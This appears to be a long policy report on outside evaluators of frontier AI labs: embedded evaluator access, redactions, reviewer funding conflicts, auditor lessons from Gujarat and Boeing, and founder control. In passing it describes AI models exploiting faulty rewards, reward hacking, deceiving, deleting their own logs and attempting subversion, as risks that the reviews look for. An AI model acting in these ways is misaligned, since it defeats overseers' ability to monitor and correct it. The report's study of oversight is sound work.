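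Companies can tightly control evaluators' work on site. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its internal monitoring. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They could still read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Their visit amounted to at most six person-weeks of work. Apollo plans to send six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks, which would leave far more time to follow up odd results.

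Evaluators learn from interviews where to look, but Apollo cannot publish everything it hears. Suppose an engineer says that the team left a faulty reward in place after noticing that the model was exploiting it. If the training records confirm this, Apollo can publish it. Otherwise Apollo needs an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct. According to terms that thezvi quotes, if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI control over any fact that exists only in its employees' memories. A reader who learns of a refusal cannot tell whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI wanted to avoid embarrassment.

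The developer then reads the draft. OpenAI's principles would give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Waiting makes sense for a security hole, because publishing before the repair would help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that training rewarded deception, which is of little use to them. Without a fixed deadline, a developer could hold back either kind of report until it finished its repairs, however long they took.

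Redaction is harder to settle, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a competitor would like to copy the program that scores a model's answers during training, but a reader needs to know how that program works to judge whether it taught the model to deceive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence of this kind, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can still publish its conclusion, though readers then have to trust its account of evidence that no outsider can see.

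Finally, the evaluator publishes its methods and conclusions, along with any questions it could not answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood had less freedom in their summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

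### What counts as enough access

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, set out the company's principles on 22 September 2026. She wants assessors to examine four areas, including the safety case for each activity, from training to external release. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. They would also test safeguards, another of the four areas, with "grey box" access, which is more than an ordinary user has but less than full access. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work according to their expertise.

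Under this approach, the access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo's own standard is the access an employee has. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo asks for all relevant data, logs and documents for a truly independent evaluation, including unfavourable information the developer would rather hide.

METR also uses an employee's access as its benchmark. In October 2026 it proposed a type of alignment assessment that looks for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Outside researchers running their own experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions", as METR put it in a quote published by Mother Jones. This access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

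The difference between employee-like access and access limited to checking a particular claim matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If a METR researcher with employee-like access noticed that a model sometimes deleted its own logs, she could rebuild the training task, change one reward and see whether the behaviour disappeared. If her access covered only a claim about a different behaviour, she would have to ask for the training code, and the developer could say it was outside the agreed scope.

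Tying access to claims has advantages too, because it exposes fewer secrets and requires the evaluator to reach a conclusion on a stated question, whereas a search for the worst plausible outcome has no natural end. But the developer helps to choose the claims, and no one checks what those claims leave out. OpenAI partly recognises this in its document, where it writes that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". Assessors can't do that if they see only the files that support the company's existing claims.

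The evaluators also want protection for themselves. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A developer can retaliate by suing an evaluator or just by not inviting them back.

### The September pledges and the October dispute

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

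Negotiations over the contracts went less smoothly. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the reviewers learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made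 major redactions.

Neither answer fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, which is editorial control in the ordinary sense. Newcomers will probably make more mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough to correct them. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole texts, but a company that can remove the evidence for a paragraph has a good deal of influence over what evaluators can write in it. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

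Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The second proposal is a normal precaution in consulting, but it would limit how many developers the few available experts could review. If Apollo's six researchers could not work with other developers during their four months at OpenAI, someone else would have to review those developers. Observers could do more harm to the review itself, because an engineer is unlikely to speak frankly about a manager's decision with a colleague from the legal department in the room.

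Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood had already described a mild form of this in their Hugging Face report. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI but stood by its findings.

### The agreements of 16 November

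OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research and METR, both mentioned above, and with Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any one agreement.

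| Assessor | Task | Length and team | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about subversion | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, data and monitoring records | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence |
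| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, assess monitoring | Two assessments, the later one agreed only provisionally | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Discussions with responsible staff as the work requires, under OpenAI's general terms | Public reporting under OpenAI's general protocol |
| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones | One report; no results on internal-only models |
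| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by examining models' internals | A team of interpretability researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

The agreements differ in purpose as well as in terms. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. Such work can make a model safer but does little to check the company. METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. Within the selected training run, it will set its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

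Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. It can also run some of its own evaluations on the models it receives. If OpenAI's tests are poor, the company may have approved earlier models on weak evidence, so this small project could affect how much weight outsiders give to many past results.

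OpenAI must approve the members of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Publishing the refusals gives OpenAI a reason to grant access. If other evaluators published such lists too, readers could compare how open different developers are.

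### What the evaluators cannot see

Several AI safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Two of the evaluators agree in part. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo has said the terms of its pilot do not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

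Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on talking to staff in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors really seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. She values those conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. Its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

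A list of approved names can miss important witnesses even if the company draws it up honestly. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run, three of them know about a serious problem, and OpenAI approves 20 people without knowing who the three are. If the choice is effectively random, the chance that the list includes none of them is about 73 per cent. With 60 names, it is about 34 per cent. In practice OpenAI would probably approve the people most closely involved, who are more likely to know about problems but may also have made the decisions under review.

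OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get company statements about what they learn informally. A longer list of employees to interview would help assessors reach missing witnesses, but an employee still couldn't raise a concern without the company knowing, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation can proceed. A confidential channel between staff and evaluators would solve this, and the evaluators could still need independent evidence before publishing anything.

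Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Formal records show what the company decided, but messages often show who had doubts and when. A company has fair reasons not to hand over every message, since many concern unrelated secrets or employees' private lives, but those reasons apply less to the channels where engineers discussed the training run under review. OpenAI could let evaluators search those channels on site, as it does with other sensitive records.

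OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo will find this hard to check, since judging the reason for a refusal often requires seeing the material. A neutral person with access to both sides' arguments could judge better than either party.

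The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious for the public. Transluce will study at least one such model but may publish only about released ones. If Transluce had found warning signs in the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, these terms would have let it tell the board committee, which receives the full report, but not Hugging Face or anyone else at risk. OpenAI may worry that results on unreleased models would reveal its plans to competitors. Transluce could address that concern by leaving out capability scores and reporting only how the model misbehaved.

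Lama Ahmad defended the programme by saying OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing the relevant safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. That expectation has some support. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The November terms also let Apollo and Transluce say publicly how redactions affected their work, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer pilot.

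The point about standards is weaker. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 may not settle every question about outsiders working on site, but it gave OpenAI a starting point. Altman also did not make his September pledge conditional on a standard, and no standard is needed to know roughly what an employee can see.

thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and the partners are credible, but sees signs that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord calls for independent evaluation but does not say how evaluators should carry it out, so a company can satisfy it with much less than employee-like access. Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation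 would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor or have the final say on much of what they investigate.

That standard would rule out almost any review that depends on the developer's consent. A more useful test is whether the restrictions could change the assessor's conclusion. Transluce can probably judge the quality of selected tests without reading Slack, although OpenAI chooses which tests it sees. Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is much more vulnerable to these restrictions, because a single incident outside the agreed models or dates would make the claim false, and Apollo would have no way to find that incident.

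### Results and other developers by December

EconoTimes reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the scope of Apollo's pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI thought the job covered only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. It is unclear from the article whether OpenAI cut the scope after signing or had always read the agreement that way, and Meinke may have been describing only the opening stage. If his description fits the whole pilot, Apollo could say something about how that part of training shaped the model, but very little about subversion during internal use.

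Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, so Transluce cannot report on all of it before then. Apart from the Hugging Face investigation, the main public result of embedding at OpenAI so far is therefore METR and Redwood's October summary of their summer visit. The evaluators found real weaknesses during that visit, which is good evidence that embedding can help a developer find faults. The visit is weaker evidence that embedding informs the public, because most of the detail stayed in the 61-page private report.

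Outsiders have already worked inside Anthropic, including the METR researcher who tested its monitors early in the year. In September Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator under the new pledge, but had not yet decided what access Faculty would have or how it would report. METR published an assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic on 5 November. According to NPR, the finding that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself. Some people responded by calling for new regulation. An outside report can therefore affect public debate even when it doesn't accuse a company of breaking a rule.

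Google and Meta took part in METR's lighter, company-wide review in early 2026. Before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Evaluators can do this kind of review without working on site, so it costs less and puts fewer secrets at risk. However, they depend more on the company's answers and are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

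Google, Meta and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, have each committed to an external auditor under the White House Accord. They could meet that commitment with an auditor that works from its own offices.

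## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord will choose its own external auditor. Although a company will not be able to dismiss its auditor's staff, it can hire a different auditor next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", in an interview reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

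### What an outside reviewer can lose

The choice of reviewer can distort the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five competent firms would put the chance of a serious flaw in a model at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent. A developer that knows their reputations can hire the firm that would say 2 per cent, half the average. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that some experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

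A reviewer that hopes for repeat business stands to lose money by reporting bad news. Suppose a review firm expects to keep a contract worth $1 million a year for five more years, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing that contract by 40 percentage points. Publishing the report would cost the firm $2 million in expected revenue, twice its annual fee.

Reviewers may also hope to work for the developer or sell it their company. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, has written that the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies limits METR's recruiting. An evaluator who could earn far more at the company under review has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody has mentioned a job. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good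 sign, but few audit fees could match an offer of that size.

METR has avoided most of these ties. It is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and bars donations from employees of frontier developers. It was previously less strict about employees. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, provided these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

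METR still uses a large amount of free computing credit from developers. The credit for its Hugging Face investigation was worth roughly $400,000, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it had in 2026. If a developer withdrew that credit, METR could probably replace it with cash.

Even a well-funded reviewer needs the developer to grant access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, though METR was free to say so and to publish its main conclusions. An evaluator that wants to return next year knows that the company can refuse, so the company can influence the evaluator without making a threat.

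Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and outside evaluators can do little about that.

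### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

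The sample was 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
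- Staff from independent engineering colleges made back-checks, in which they returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

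Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This is strong evidence that the difference came from incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollutants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks.

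### Differences between chimneys and AI models

The finding about auditors probably applies to AI. Someone who tests AI models has much the same reasons to please a client as someone who tests chimneys, and could lose far larger contracts. Outsiders are also less likely to catch a dishonest AI reviewer, because few of them can repeat the work.

Back-checks should also work for AI reviews when a test can be repeated. Suppose a reviewer falsifies five results and a second team repeats a random fifth of all the tests. The second team has about a 67 per cent chance of repeating at least one test with a false result, or about 89 per cent if the reviewer falsified ten. The second team needs the same version of the model and the same settings, so the developer would have to preserve both.

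However, a second instrument can settle whether a plant's emissions exceed the legal limit, whereas reviewers of AI models often disagree about what to measure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended on how it counted cheating. A second reviewer who preferred a different figure would not have shown that METR's was false, and a regulator that tied pay to accuracy would first have to decide which figure was accurate.

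A benefit comparable to the fall in pollution is less likely in AI, because Gujarat's regulator could punish or close a plant that broke the limits. Plants therefore had a strong reason to clean up once their auditors reported honestly. Most outside reviewers of AI report to the developer, the public or both, and neither an evaluator's warning nor an adverse Illinois audit will directly stop a release. Changing who pays might make reports about AI more honest without making developers much safer.

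Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Many engineers can measure smoke, and an auditor assigned to one Gujarat plant could do much the same work at the next. AI reviewers are less interchangeable, because an expert on weapons-related biology cannot do the work of an expert on training records.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft with extensive help from Boeing's own staff.

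The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and at Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing selected, managed and paid them, and only Boeing controlled their careers.

After an investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its Democratic majority published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. According to the report, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. The usual assumption was that a pilot would respond in about four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

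Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, and 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also criticized the FAA, whose managers had overruled its technical specialists on some safety questions and sided with Boeing. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people who act for it and forbids company supervisors from interfering with them.

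Boeing's representatives were company employees, so the case is weak evidence about outside firms. It is more relevant to the White House Accord, in which each signatory promised to set up an internal team to check its own monitoring. A government that relied on such a team's word would repeat the FAA's arrangement. The conduct of the FAA's managers also suggests that taxpayer funding does not guarantee a public authority's independence.

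### Anthropic, Accenture and Faculty

Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's work includes attacking models to find their faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

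Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. It justified this by the importance and urgency of the work, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

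The two companies already did a lot of business together:

- In March 2024, Accenture (2024) announced that more than 1,400 of its engineers would train to use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service.
- In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to learn to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tens of thousands of its developers were to get Claude Code, the company's programming tool.
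- By September 2026, Accenture had become the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.
- Accenture also sells a security product, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic.

The fee is probably the smaller problem. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract, though its subsidiary Faculty depends on it far more.

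Accenture has more to lose from the findings themselves. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, customers might cancel projects Accenture had sold them, and Accenture would have to worry about the tools its own developers use. It would have these reasons to hesitate even if a government paid Faculty. Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers in the long term, would therefore leave the larger conflict in place.

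Some arguments also favor Accenture. Anthropic says the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations. A consultant that recommends Claude to thousands of clients also has good reason to learn about its faults before they do. And Accenture isn't tied to one developer. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December 2025 deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it could move some clients from one company's models to the other's. But the OpenAI partnership would create the same conflict if Accenture evaluated OpenAI.

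The researchers' open letter of September also set three minimum conditions for an evaluator to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

Accenture's fee can satisfy the letter, provided Anthropic pays the same amount whatever Faculty finds. Accenture's other business with Anthropic cannot, because it includes a joint business group and tens of thousands of Claude users. The word "significant" is open to some argument, but not enough to exclude ties of that size.

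Financial auditing has a similar rule. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Claude and selling services built on it. Deloitte and PwC would face the same choice, since they also belong to the partner network through which Anthropic supports consultants who deploy Claude.

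Anthropic published its own criteria on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm whose developers write software with Claude Code depends on Anthropic operationally to some extent, though it could switch to a competitor's tool at some expense. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it explained how Accenture meets these criteria.

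METR, which also works inside Anthropic, has no such ties. Its six researchers there have company laptops and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, while the biosafety group SecureBio does narrower work in the lowest. If METR and Faculty examined some of the same questions, readers could compare a paid evaluator's findings with an unpaid one's. But Anthropic assigns evaluators to tiers, so it still controls how much each can see.

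### Six remedies

Anthropic would like reviewers to be paid from pooled or government money instead of directly by developers. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed or borrowed several other ways to make reviewers less dependent on the developers they review.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The developer no longer pays the reviewer directly | The developer may still choose the reviewer and control access |
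| Assignment by a regulator | The developer no longer chooses the reviewer | The reviewer's hopes of other business or a job |
| Licensing with revocation | A careless or dishonest reviewer can lose the right to work | The developer still chooses among the licensed firms and pays them |
| Cooling-off period | A reviewer cannot soon take a job with the developer, or the reverse | Fees, repeat business and access |
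| Disclosure | Readers learn about the ties | The ties themselves |
| Liability | Victims can sue a negligent reviewer | The developer's choice, fees and control of access |

A common fund could collect a levy from every frontier developer, and the amount would not depend on what reviewers found. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a developer that earned $500 million a year would pay $500,000, enough for an AAL-1 audit, and one that earned $50 billion would pay $50 million. But whoever runs the fund becomes the reviewers' client. If developers sit on its board or can stop contributing, together they regain much of the influence they gave up. A government-run fund avoids this problem but is exposed to budget cuts.

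Having a regulator assign reviewers addresses the bias that arises when developers choose their own. The Gujarat trial supports this approach, at least when combined with central payment and back-checks. The approach needs a law requiring developers to admit the assigned reviewer, since a company that dislikes the reviewer could otherwise answer slowly and hand over incomplete files. It also concentrates power in whoever makes the assignments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times.

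The FRONTIER Act would introduce licensing for reviewers of the largest developers. Licensing works only if the regulator is willing to revoke a licence. If there were only three licensed firms, revoking one licence would leave the other two to take on all the work, so the regulator might prefer to issue a warning. Removing a bad firm would be easier if there were thirty. Flawed reviews can also take years to come to light, because a dangerous model may do no harm for a long time.

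A cooling-off period would bar a reviewer from joining a company soon after assessing it, and a former employee from assessing the company soon after leaving. This would protect against reviewers doing favours in exchange for jobs, but it would make evaluation work less attractive when developers already pay much more. It would also exclude people who know a company unusually well. Miles Brundage, for example, led OpenAI's teams on policy research and AGI readiness before he founded AVERI (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). A long enough cooling-off period would have prevented him from assessing OpenAI.

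Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and disqualifies no reviewers, but it can make biased advice worse. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the volunteers did not discount it enough. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect, so the effect may be weaker among them, but a sentence about funding at the end of a report is unlikely to correct a bias in its findings.

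Liability gives reviewers a reason to be careful even when the client wants a quick approval. But the worst losses would far exceed what a reviewer could pay. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover about 7 per cent of a $1 billion loss, and it might be hard to show in court that a better review would have prevented the loss. Fear of lawsuits could also lead reviewers to fill their reports with caveats or refuse to review the riskiest models, which need it most. The FRONTIER Act would largely rule out reviewers' liability for catastrophic harm.

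### A shortage of people

Any remedy that excludes someone is harder to apply when few reviewers are qualified. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. The six people it has placed at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number, and it also has work to do at OpenAI. If a regulator assigned a six-person team to each of the Accord's six signatories, it would need 36 qualified evaluators at once, and more to allow for illness, conflicts of interest and the different specialities each review requires.

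Money alone won't solve this quickly. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year, more than five times METR's commitments for 2026, but their programme will recruit from the same small group of experts. Most people with the relevant skills still work for the developers, according to a Fortune (2026) essay on the FRONTIER Act. The essay predicts that mandatory verification would create a market and draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field. That is plausible over several years, and Illinois's audit duty, which starts in 2028, gives firms some reason to begin hiring now.

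Donations let evaluators grow without selling their services to developers, but people may also doubt an evaluator's independence because of its donors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. Both statements can be true, because METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its supporters also include charitable foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and this variety makes it less likely that any one donor could influence a report.

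While reviewers remain scarce, the back-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A regulator that could not staff a second full review of every developer could still pay a few independent experts to repeat a random fifth of the tests. The developer might keep choosing and paying its main reviewer for now, but that reviewer would know that someone else could expose a false result.

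## The case against leaving the decision to founders

A reviewer who reports a danger honestly still depends on someone else to act on it, and at several frontier developers that person is a founder. Founder-only control means that founders can make or reverse safety decisions and no one independent of them can stop them. A company can have a full board and an outside auditor and still be under founder-only control if the founders can ignore or replace both.

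The argument against it has four steps:

1. Founders have shares in the company, reputations that depend on it and a strong belief in what it makes.
2. They appoint the people who are supposed to check them.
3. If they misjudge a system's safety, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
4. Their approval alone is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

Even a founder who is neither greedy nor dishonest may be slow to believe a bad test result if they expect the product to cure diseases.

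### What founders stand to gain and lose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held about 245 million of its shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20.4 billion at the $83 a share that investors paid when the company listed in November. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Giving away 80 per cent of his would leave Amodei with about $4.1 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive, though someone who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be large.

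Not every founder has such a stake. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, received no equity when the company restructured in October 2025, but his position and reputation still depended on its success.

Owning shares can also make founders cautious, because a disaster could wipe out their wealth, but they can't lose more than they have. Suppose a founder owns the whole of a company worth $20 billion and is considering a release with a 95 per cent chance of adding $2 billion to its value and a 5 per cent chance of destroying it. On average the founder gains $0.9 billion. If the disaster would also cost outsiders $100 billion, their average loss is $5 billion, so the release is a good bet for the founder but a bad one overall.

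Founders' beliefs, like their financial interests, can push them toward release. A founder who thinks competitors are less careful has a reason to release first, since delay would give those competitors an advantage. Two founders can each believe the other is less careful, even though at most one of them can be right.

### How founders choose their overseers

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Many founders keep control of this process through super-voting shares, which usually carry ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one. If all of a founder's shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9.1 per cent of the shares for a majority of the votes.

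Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 per cent of the shares, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Other early investors also had super-voting shares when Facebook listed in 2012, but voting power became more concentrated as they sold theirs (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*).

Elon Musk has more control of SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in 2026. Before SpaceX listed in June, he had roughly 85 per cent of the votes and about 94 per cent of the super-voting Class B shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. SpaceX sold about 5 per cent of the company as one-vote shares in the listing, which alone could not have reduced his share of the votes below about 81 per cent.

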